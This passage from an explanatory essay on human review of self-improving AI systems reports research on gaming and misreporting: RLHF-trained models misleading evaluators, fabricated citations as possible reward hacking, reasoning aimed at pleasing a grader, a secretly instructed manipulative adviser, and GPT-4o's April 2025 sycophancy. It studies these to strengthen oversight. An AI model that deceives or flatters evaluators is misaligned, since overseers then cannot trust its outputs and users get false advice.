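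Reading faster lets reviewers check more answers, but it can lower $s$. The number of faults a reviewer can expect to catch in an hour is proportional to $s$ divided by the time spent on each answer, so cutting the time from ten minutes to five helps only if $s$ stays above 0.35. If $s$ falls to 0.3, the panel reads twice as many answers but catches fewer faults. For errors that reviewers cannot recognise at all, $s$ is zero, so no sample is large enough to catch them.

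### Sampling by risk

The panel can do much better if it knows where to look. Suppose 5% of the answers concern infants or drug doses, and these contain 80% of the serious errors. The error rate among them is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.05} = 0.016,$$

or sixteen times the average. Now 266 reviews give a 95% chance of catching at least one fault. That is about 44 hours of work, which the ten reviewers could finish within their weekly day.

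The gain depends on how well the category predicts errors. If infants and drug doses accounted for only 5% of the errors, reading those answers first would be no better than reading at random. Even in the favourable case, the panel misses the 20% of errors that lie outside the category. This is a particular problem for a self-improving system, because developers choose risk categories largely from past failures, and a revision can introduce errors in kinds of answers that used to be safe. Developers can reserve part of the sample for randomly chosen answers, but that leaves fewer reviews for the category where the panel expects most of the errors.

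AI can also make the cues that reviewers use to decide how closely to check code less reliable. Some developers told Newman and colleagues that they used to save time by reading a trusted coworker's code less rigorously. Now they often can't tell how much of a pull request the coworker wrote or even read. One said that every change now needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's.

Some users of coding agents have moved from checking every step to watching and intervening when needed. According to a summary of Anthropic's research published by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, new users of Anthropic's agent Claude Code approve all its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they are still paying some attention, but interrupting only helps with problems they can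 notice while the agent is working.

### Comprehension audits

Another proposal is to test whether developers understand what their AI systems have produced. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes how such audits would work at the leading AI companies. Independent auditors with access to a company's code and documents would choose a contribution, such as a new training recipe or a completed experiment, which may consist of hundreds of small code changes across many pull requests. After studying it, the auditors would call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, much like the oral examination of a thesis. The developers would explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display their work, but they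 would have to answer questions themselves.

Each important aspect of the design, the code and the development process must have at least one person who can show a thorough understanding of it. The standard for experimental results is somewhat lower, and nobody has to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands. The auditors assess what people understood when they approved the work, so studying just before the audit isn't supposed to help.

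A contribution fails if there is even one critical gap in understanding. Its development then stops, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. The same restrictions apply if the meeting doesn't take place in time, and they stay in force during an appeal. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. A gap in a less critical area leads to a conditional pass, with a deadline for fixing it.

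Bodkin and colleagues calculate the number of audits needed with the formula above, assuming that auditors never miss a failure. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. If auditors recognise only 70% of failures, the numbers rise to 24 and 130. These numbers are manageable because the audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding, in which failures are far more common than one in a thousand.

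Nobody has tried the method yet. Bodkin and colleagues call for a pilot in which the company would have to review and respond to the findings but would not have to commit to halting work. Their data come from AI developers' public code repositories and measure how much people review code, not how well they understand it. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as on pull requests in early 2024, before coding agents were common. For pull requests with no detected use of AI, the figure was 46%. The drop may well reflect declining attention, but wordier code would also lower the number of comments per line. The share of pull requests without detected AI use that received a human review held steady at about 80%.

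The prospect of an audit might encourage developers to read more carefully, even if auditors examine few contributions. Bodkin and colleagues cite some indirect support for this, a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

The auditors need to be as expert as the people they question and to spend a long time inside the company, and a failed audit can delay a release. Auditors may also be lenient if the company pays them or can withdraw their access. Even a team that understood every part of a revision to the health-question system could fail to notice that it had made the answers less true, so somebody would have to read the answers as well.

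### The supply of expert reviewers

More reviewers would help with all of this, if companies could find them. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spends 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At that rate, the 713 hours of reading for each weekly version would require roughly 70 to 120 people. In a health system, these reviewers would also need medical knowledge.

Expertise is hard to add quickly. He et al. cite research finding that the ability to evaluate and debug AI output remained concentrated among experienced developers, and another study finding that AI-assisted programming left more maintenance to a shrinking number of experienced reviewers. Their own company increased its number of reviewers by half in about a year, but the load per reviewer still doubled.

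AI may also be weakening the training that makes people experts. Junior developers have long learned from reviewers' comments on their code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% agreed that review now feels less like an opportunity for mentoring, while 19% disagreed. One developer said he was passing comments through to his colleagues' AI models. Respondents also agreed, by 50% to 28%, that review had become less valuable for learning new approaches to coding. These are impressions, but experiments also suggest that AI help can impede learning. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average they weren't significantly faster. A company that saves time by letting juniors rely on AI may have fewer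 people able to check its AI a few years later.

Current reviewers are also getting tired. In the same survey, 56% felt more mentally drained by code review than before, and 24% disagreed. Asking them to read more would raise $n$ in the sampling formula but might well lower $s$.

### Automating review or slowing the loop

Companies have adopted automated review faster than any other response, and it is improving quickly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on pull requests that had introduced bugs that people later confirmed. On 1,000 tasks from open-source projects, the best reviewer identified the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. That is close to the $s$ of 0.7 assumed above, and AI reviewers do not get tired. The best reviewer also found 64.2%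 of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging, many of which human reviewers had presumably missed.

The test is a limited guide to whether AI can replace human reviewers. It counts only bugs that people eventually found, so it can't show how many bugs both people and the AI reviewers missed. The AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on private company code, where finding a bug more often requires knowledge of the wider project. Automated review also doesn't seem to have relieved the people who use it. Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up. Developers who used it reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because the busiest were the most likely to try it. People would also have to keep checking the automated judge of truthfulness against their own standard.

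The remaining option is to produce less output, or to produce it more slowly. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of online discussions among developers, describes a team whose six reviewers received 30 pull requests a day. Some developers already limit what they review. Reviewers on another team in the study refuse any pull request of 500 lines or more, and the software project Pi automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust, according to the blog post *the final bottleneck*. Such rules protect reviewers' time, but they also turn away good work and give newcomers fewer chances to prove themselves.

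The developers of the health-question system could slow down by releasing new versions less often. The ten reviewers read 480 answers a week, which gives them a 29% chance of catching a fault in a weekly version. If the developers released a new version every nine weeks, the same reviewers could read 4,320 answers from each one and would have a 95% chance, with no extra hiring or training. But users would wait up to nine weeks for improvements, including corrections to known errors, unless the developers released urgent corrections separately and had the panel check those too.

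A company competing to build the most capable AI may also fall behind if it waits. Anthropic argues that slowing the technology would probably be good if it gave people more time to deal with the consequences, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. It says a pause by one company alone would mainly change which company is in front. Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers did the same and each could verify that the others had stopped. The systems to verify this don't exist yet.

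## What happens when a system is selected on mistaken human judgements?

Reviewers sometimes misjudge an answer even when they have time to read it, and in a self-improvement loop their mistake can become part of the system. If the panel scores a soothing but false answer about fever above a true one, the next version of the health-question system builds on the false answer. The damage depends on how often reviewers make such mistakes and, even more, on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

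### How often people accept wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured human error on two tasks. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. They could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

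The readers accepted between 41% and 47% of the wrong answers, and the students accepted about 30% of the wrong programs. Readers guessing at random would have accepted half. The time limit probably explains much of the readers' error rate, since an average passage takes about 15 minutes to read. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had supplied the reference answers, so the questions were within human ability.

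People who can't check an answer in the time they have tend to judge it by its appearance. In a study by Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), *Plausibility as Failure*, three academics scored chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They gave credit for length and for the number of references, often regardless of whether the references were relevant or real. Asked about the rights of bus passengers whose trip is delayed, Google's Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat wrote 386, but Gemini's information was not proportionately better. The chatbots were also asked what had changed in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed the changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected.

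The evaluators also confused criteria that their forms listed separately, such as correctness and depth, so a more detailed answer could be rated as more correct. All three evaluators belonged to the research team, so the study illustrates these habits but doesn't show how common they are. Oliveira and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in which people trusted answers more if the answers contained phrases such as "I am sure". People also trusted longer answers more, even when those answers were less accurate.

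Expertise helps evaluators judge answers, but only on subjects it covers. The mathematicians who graded the Erdős answers rejected 137 that the AI verifier had passed, which few lay readers could have done. A pharmacist who knows the right dose of paracetamol doesn't need to judge an answer about it by tone or length, but may be little better placed than a patient to judge one about a rare skin disease. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* missed errors even though they were researchers who knew the purpose of the experiment. Wen and colleagues chose people with relevant skills but did not compare stronger evaluators with weaker ones, so the study's error rates can't show how much specialist knowledge would have helped.

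### The best of 100 candidates

Error rates this high might seem to make selection useless, but a simple model shows otherwise. Suppose the developers of the health-question system generate 100 candidate versions and the panel scores each of them once. Measure quality $q$ from the average candidate, in units that give it a variance of 1. Each score is

$$x = q + e,$$

where the error $e$ is normally distributed, independent of quality, and also has a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. If quality is normally distributed too, the highest of 100 scores lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about $2.51 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.55$.

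Some of that score is luck. With normal distributions, the expected quality of a candidate that scored $x$ is

$$E[q \mid x] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,x,$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. Both are 1 here, so half the score is quality, and the winner's true quality is about 1.77. The panel has overestimated the winner by a factor of two.

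Selection has still helped a great deal. A randomly chosen candidate would have a quality of 0 on average, and a panel that made no errors would have chosen one with a quality of about 2.51, so this very noisy panel achieves 71% of the possible gain. Adding candidates helps further: with 10,000 of them, the winner scores about 5.45 and has a true quality of about 2.72. The overestimate grows from 1.77 to 2.72, but the developers still get a better system.

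They can also find out how much they overestimated the winner of the 100 by having new reviewers score it. If the new reviewers' errors were independent of the first panel's, they would give it about 1.77 on average, because the errors that raised its first score would not carry over to the new reviews.

### When selection makes a system worse

Selection does harm when the error depends on the answer itself. One case is an error that grows as quality falls. Suppose that for every point of quality an answer lacks, it gains $k$ points of undeserved credit, perhaps because a model that doesn't know the exceptions to a rule writes a smoother answer than one that lists them. Then $e = -kq + u$, where $u$ is independent noise with a variance of 1, and the score becomes

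$$x = (1-k)\,q + u.$$

If $k$ is 0.5, the best-scoring of 100 candidates has an average quality of about 1.12, less than 1.77 but still a gain. If $k$ is 1, the undeserved credit exactly cancels the differences in quality, and choosing the top scorer is no better than choosing at random. If $k$ is 1.5, the top scorer's average quality is −1.12, so the panel would do better to choose at random.

A worse answer scores higher only if its undeserved bonus outweighs its loss of quality. This is a demanding condition and is unlikely to hold for every kind of answer. It is easier to imagine it holding when the person giving the score is mistaken. For example, a parent who is sure that a baby's fever is only teething may prefer an answer that agrees, even though the answer gets worse the more completely it agrees.

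The second case is an error that the next version can inherit and enlarge. Suppose that in each round the developers offer the panel two versions of equal quality, one with answers 10% longer than now and one with answers shorter by the same factor. The reviewers have a slight liking for length and choose the longer version 60% of the time. After 100 rounds they have chosen it about 60 times and the shorter one about 40 times, a net gain of 20 steps. The answers are then

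$$1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$$

times as long as at the start, so a reply of 200 words has grown to about 1,350. The reviewers' taste has not changed at all, and in any single round it hardly showed. Unlike an extra point for every answer, a preference for length does not cancel out of these comparisons, because the two versions differ in length.

Long answers aren't necessarily false, so this second kind of error is harmful only if the favoured feature makes answers worse in some way. Extra words might hide a warning, or more confidence might mean fewer caveats. Reviewers will usually reject a longer version if it also contains an obvious mistake. But once the easy improvements have been made, reviewers can see little difference in quality between the remaining candidates, so a small bias decides more of the choices. The same thing happens even before the system has improved if the evaluator can't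 see differences in quality.

This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. For example, the length of an answer may be a fair sign of the care that went into it until a self-improvement loop starts selecting for length.

### Training a model on human approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. Their error rates came from models that had learned by imitating human answers or correct programs. They then trained these models further by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict people's verdicts, and training adjusts the first model to get better predicted verdicts. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site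 where users compare the replies of two models.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how students had checked programs in a pilot. The students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, and the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest in a set that averaged 34 tests.

New evaluations followed, on 250 questions for each task, and the evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The table gives the share of wrong outputs they accepted, on questions that both versions got wrong:

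| Task | Source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | General human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely rose. In the first row's setting, the evaluators' error rate across all answers, right and wrong, rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, since the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

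RLHF had changed the model's outputs in ways that defeated the evaluators' usual checks. Before RLHF, a model arguing for a wrong answer sometimes contradicted itself halfway through. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and the quotations and statistics it invented were more convincing. Wrong programs now passed the few tests that students thought to write, and they were harder to read, which left the students more dependent on those tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the student had written but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed at least one of the student's tests.

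As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### A flaw in the experiment

The reading experiment had a serious problem, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code and found that the reward models scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, without the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not assess whether it was right. The model in training was given the passage, but the code had cut it so short that 86–88% of the questions were no longer answerable, according to checks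 by another AI model.

The evaluator could not see quality and the model could not improve it, so training could improve almost nothing except persuasiveness. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences using a newer language model, with the full passage available to both models and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas Wen and colleagues had seen no improvement. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passage again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their reproduction of the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. That did not happen with the newer set-up, even with the cuts, so the original result seems to have depended on details of the older one.

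The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help, and that the paper does not mention the restriction. Their own test covered only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. This fault is milder, and nobody has shown what happens without it.

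The human results are still valid as a measurement of people. Given those outputs and time limits, evaluators accepted far more wrong answers after the model's training than before. The experiment can't show how far ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that sees the relevant text, would push a model towards wrong answers that evaluators accept. The rerun suggests that a model will often improve by giving right answers when it can produce them and the evaluator can recognise them. That offers little reassurance about questions where reviewers have little ability to check answers or recognise right ones, and many questions about truthfulness are of this kind.

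### What newer models add

False citations are a good test case because an invented reference looks real to anyone who doesn't look it up. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Some were base models, which are trained only to continue text, and others had been post-trained to act as assistants. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. Asking explicitly for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained models but not in most of the base models.

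Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that used only surface features of the citations and did not check whether the cited works existed. It rated the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time because that output contained more citations. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure*, who also gave credit for the number of references, might well have favored that output too.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse on what it stands for. Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are an example is "possibly, but not proven". He had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, but it did not. Models that have learned to follow instructions may supply sources because they were asked to. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training and measures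 the effect on citations.

Qi and colleagues (2026), in an experiment that Naboulsi describes, did intervene in training, using a frontier-scale model. They deliberately chose 80 training environments in which a model could score highly without doing the task properly. Misaligned behaviour then appeared far outside those environments, and in 27% of episodes the model's reasoning showed signs of trying to please the grader. On many standard alignment tests, the model looked no worse than before this training. Because the researchers chose the environments for their weaknesses, the experiment shows what strong selection on a faulty score can do, but provides little evidence of how often ordinary training has the same effects.

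### Persuasion and fact checking

A stronger model may also be better at persuading the person who judges it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Most conversations lasted about 15 minutes.

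The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and stood to win up to £1,000. They moved people's views 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then practised against the AI that had outperformed them, but it was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

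The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words a reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit cut the number of checkable claims in its conversations from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

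These results don't measure how well people check facts, so they don't show that AI could persuade a pharmacist to approve the wrong dose. A public policy proposal has no reference answer, and someone who changes their mind about it may have good reasons. Nobody asked or paid the participants to find errors. They were also talking with a partner who was trying to persuade them, whereas a reviewer usually reads a finished answer and may have a rubric and a search engine.

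The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up, with a correlation of 0.05. False claims were also as closely linked as true ones to a feeling of having learned a lot. So a reader's impression of an answer is a poor guide to its accuracy, and long answers full of claims benefit from this. Knowing the subject helped only a little, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

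When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. In a self-improvement loop, this fading would come too late, because the developers act on people's judgements within days.

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) studied decisions in which one option was better than the others. For example, people chose between two job candidates, or between investment funds with different fees, after talking to an AI adviser. When the adviser had secret instructions to push a particular outcome, usually a worse one, people chose that outcome 65.4% of the time. This fell to 30.4% when a second model privately warned them. Some people would have made the bad choice without the adviser, so manipulation doesn't account for the whole 65.4%. The adviser was also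 following instructions. In a loop that nobody had set up to deceive, such behaviour would matter only if the system acquired it through selection.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI has published an account of one such failure in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it also endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

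According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, which reflect such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to how the model uses memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

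A small calculation shows how a new signal can tip the balance. Suppose a flattering answer loses 2 points on the main signal and gains 3 on the users' signal, and let $w$ be the weight of the users' signal. The net reward for flattery is

$$-2(1-w) + 3w = 5w - 2.$$

The result is −1 when $w = 0.2$, so training discourages flattery, and +0.5 when $w = 0.5$, so training encourages it. The sign changes at $w = 0.4$, so a modest change in weight can reverse what the model learns even if neither signal changes. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have played a part.

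Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But such a test relies partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped to shape the update. If users' ratings favour agreeable answers, they will do so in both training and the test. The second set of reviewers in the example of 100 candidates could expose the winner's luck because their errors were independent, which these users' errors were not.

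OpenAI's expert testers came closer to catching the problem. They were experienced designers of model behaviour who knew the company's published guidelines, and some of them reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. The company chose its users' approval over the unease of a few experts, which it now calls the wrong decision. The episode is a rare direct comparison of expert and ordinary judges of the same system, though there are no error rates for either group.

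By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what matters, because a user who enjoys being told that a bad plan is brilliant may feel differently after trying it, but it also takes longer to measure.

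The problem reaches beyond one update. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when people's preferences bias a reward model and that bias then changes how the trained system behaves. Although Chandna and colleagues have doubts about the reading experiment, they accept that optimising on users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products. They distinguish users' feedback from that of annotators, whom a company hires to judge answers. An annotator can work from instructions and has no stake in the answer, while a user who presses the thumbs-up button is often judging advice about their own life.

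OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planning an extra trial phase with volunteers. It also committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to stop a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update, but someone would still have had to decide that a feeling no tester had traced to sycophancy was enough reason to hold back a version that users liked.

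## Do human standards move when the judged system stays the same?

In April 2025, ChatGPT's users were reacting to a model that OpenAI had just changed. People also complain that an AI assistant has got worse when it may not have changed. Sometimes they are right, since companies update models without renaming them. But someone who has used increasingly better AI for a year might also be disappointed by an answer that once pleased them. To separate the two explanations, researchers need people to judge the same unchanged systems over a long period, without knowing which ones they are judging.

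### A million votes on unchanged models

Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, produced such a record by accident. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two models the site has picked, and then chooses a winner, declares a tie or votes "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the verdict.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed the site's public log from 1 May 2023 to 14 August 2024. Of nearly 1.8 million votes, they kept the 1,260,967 in which both models were fixed versions, covering 106 models in 2,231 pairs. A fixed version was either a dated release that the vendor promises not to change, such as gpt-4-0613, or an open model with a single published set of weights. The researchers dropped names such as gemini-pro, which can point to a newer model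 from one month to the next.

The four buttons collect absolute and comparative verdicts together. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and let $r$ be the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter presses "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r,$$

which is an absolute verdict. A vote for A or B, which the researchers call decisive, is a comparative one. If $r$ rises and nothing else changes, more votes go to "both are bad", while the voters who still pick a winner may go on picking the same one.

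The overall monthly rate of "both are bad" votes would be a misleading measure of voters' standards, because the models on the site kept changing. Suppose that in the first month the site has only one pair of weak models, and voters reject both answers 20% of the time. A year later they reject the same pair 35% of the time, but three-quarters of the votes are now about a stronger pair, which they reject 15% of the time. The overall rate is still $0.25 \times 35 + 0.75 \times 15 = 20\%$, although voters have become much harsher about the only pair they judged in both months.

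Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore compared each pair only with itself. In its simplest form, their model is

$$P(\text{both are bad}) = \alpha_p + \beta t,$$

where $t$ is the number of months since the start, $\alpha_p$ is a separate level for each pair $p$, and $\beta$ is the average monthly change. Since every pair has its own level, a strong pair replacing a weak one has no effect on $\beta$. Only a change in the verdicts on the same two models does.

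| Verdict on the same pair | Average share | Monthly change, May 2023 to August 2024 | Monthly change, January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer is better | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model wins, among decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

The rise of 1.71 points has a standard error of 0.18, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The rise is barely visible in the raw figures for the whole site. Voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, much as in the invented example. Over the same months, the models improved enough that one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win.

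### How large was the rise?

Chen, Zheng and Zhu calculate that, at 1.71 points a month, the share of rejections would grow by about 21 points in a year. Their month-by-month estimates show a slower rise of about 1.2 points a month, with voters rejecting the same pairs 17.8 points more often in August 2024 than in May 2023. The 1.71-point figure is probably higher because it gives more weight to 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes and the rise was steeper.

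Around 7 August 2024, near the end of the log, daily traffic jumped from about 5,800 votes to 7,500, and the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by 8.7 points. The people who arrived that week may have differed from the usual voters. Without the last week, the average rise is 1.56 points a month.

Weighted by votes, the typical pair was on the site for only 2.1 months, so the long trend comes from many short, overlapping comparisons. The rise was 1.54 points a month among pairs judged over at least three months, and 1.10 among the few that lasted six months or more. These long-lived pairs were mostly open models from 2023. An estimate of 1 to 2 points a month seems safe, but a more exact figure depends on which pairs and months get the most weight.

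Fourteen model pairs had at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024, so the two periods can be compared without a regression. "Both are bad" became more common in every pair, and its overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came on average 5.3 months after the earlier ones, which makes the rise about 1.5 percentage points a month. The fourteen include gpt-4-0613 against claude-2.0, one of the strongest pairings of 2023, and pairs of small open models. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all fourteen rising would be 1 in 16,384, but the pairs overlap in time and could have been affected by the same disturbances, so they count for less than fourteen independent tests.

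### Did people still prefer the same answers?

Human standards did move in 2024. Between January and August, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Over the same period, when voters chose a winner between models of clearly different strength, they picked the stronger one about two-thirds of the time, with no trend. A change in that share of up to 1.9 points in either direction is within the margin of error.

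The stronger model's share of decisive votes was less steady in 2023. It fell as far as 9.4 points below its May level, then partly recovered, and from December onwards it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. The figure of +0.13 in the table comes from a straight line fitted through this dip and recovery, so it shows neither. Votes were few in 2023 and concentrated on a small set of early models, which may be why the share moved so much. Even so, the claim that comparative verdicts stayed stable is well supported only for 2024.

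The stronger model's share is measured across all pairs, so it could have stayed the same even if some pairs moved towards the stronger model and others moved away. A rising standard can also change this share. As voters become harder to please, some comparisons that used to produce a winner end in "both are bad". The stronger model's share of the remaining votes stays the same only if it would have won those lost comparisons about as often as it wins the rest, which seems to have been roughly true in 2024.

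### The same voters and the new ones

The average verdict on a site can become harsher without anyone changing their mind if enthusiasts arrive first and sceptics later. Studies of online reviews have often explained the declining ratings of unchanged products this way.

To test this, Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed individual voters using scrambled codes derived from their network addresses. The 24,508 codes with votes spread over at least a month made up only 6% of codes but 29% of votes. Within the same code, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. The strictest version compares the same code's votes on the same pair of models at least a month apart. In the 11,642 votes that qualify, the rise was 2.30 points a month with a standard error of 0.68, which is less precise but clearly above zero.

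Some of this rise is associated with practice on the site. In any given month, voters who had cast at least ten votes were 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers than voters who had cast fewer. Adjusting for the number of earlier votes reduces the rise within the same code from 1.90 points a month to 1.50. Voters were no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model.

First votes became harsher too. When only the first vote from each code was counted, votes cast a month later were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair. By August 2024, a first vote was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than in May 2023. These voters had no recorded history on Arena, so if they were newcomers, they already had higher standards when they arrived.

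A network address doesn't reliably identify one person, though. A whole office can share an address, and a provider can reassign one to another household, so what looks like one voter changing their mind may be two different voters. A regular voter who moves to a new network looks like a newcomer, so the votes logged as first votes would reflect more experience than real first votes do. Neither problem would produce a rise if individual standards and the mix of voters both stayed the same. But both make it harder to tell whether voters changed their standards or were replaced by other voters, and the log can't fully separate the two.

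### Prompts, servers and buttons

Even if the models stayed the same, the questions might have become harder. The log contains no text from the questions or answers, but it records the language, the length, whether a question involves code or mathematics, and seven tags for features such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. A language model assigned the tags afterwards, using the same written criteria for every question. After adjusting for all the tags, the language and the code and mathematics markers, the rise is 1.63 points a month. For easy questions in English with a single reply, it is 1.30. The rise also appears separately in each of the seven most common languages.

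But the tags are crude. A question about what a fever is and one about a rare drug interaction can carry the same tags. The recorded features, including conversation length, account for only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair, although single votes are so variable that no list of features would account for most of it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated how much the unrecorded features would have to matter to eliminate the rise. If those features were as strongly tied to the trend as the recorded ones, the rise would still be 0.98 points a month if a complete list could explain 10% of the variation, and it would disappear only if the list could explain 23%.

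The best test would use the same question, asked repeatedly. Some questions in the log are marked as recurring very often, and for these the estimate is 1.61 points a month, close to the main figure. But there are too few of them for a precise estimate, and the margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 3.5. Of the 28 versions of the analysis reported together, this is the only one that isn't statistically significant. The marked group also contains many different questions whose mix could change, so it doesn't hold the question fixed.

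A fixed model can also behave differently if its host gives it new standing instructions or a shorter limit on its answers. Such changes would often alter the length of its answers. The researchers tested 40 long-serving models for stable answer length, and only eight passed. Answers from the small version of Llama 3, for example, grew by about 5% a month. Either a shift in what people asked or a change by the host could explain that growth.

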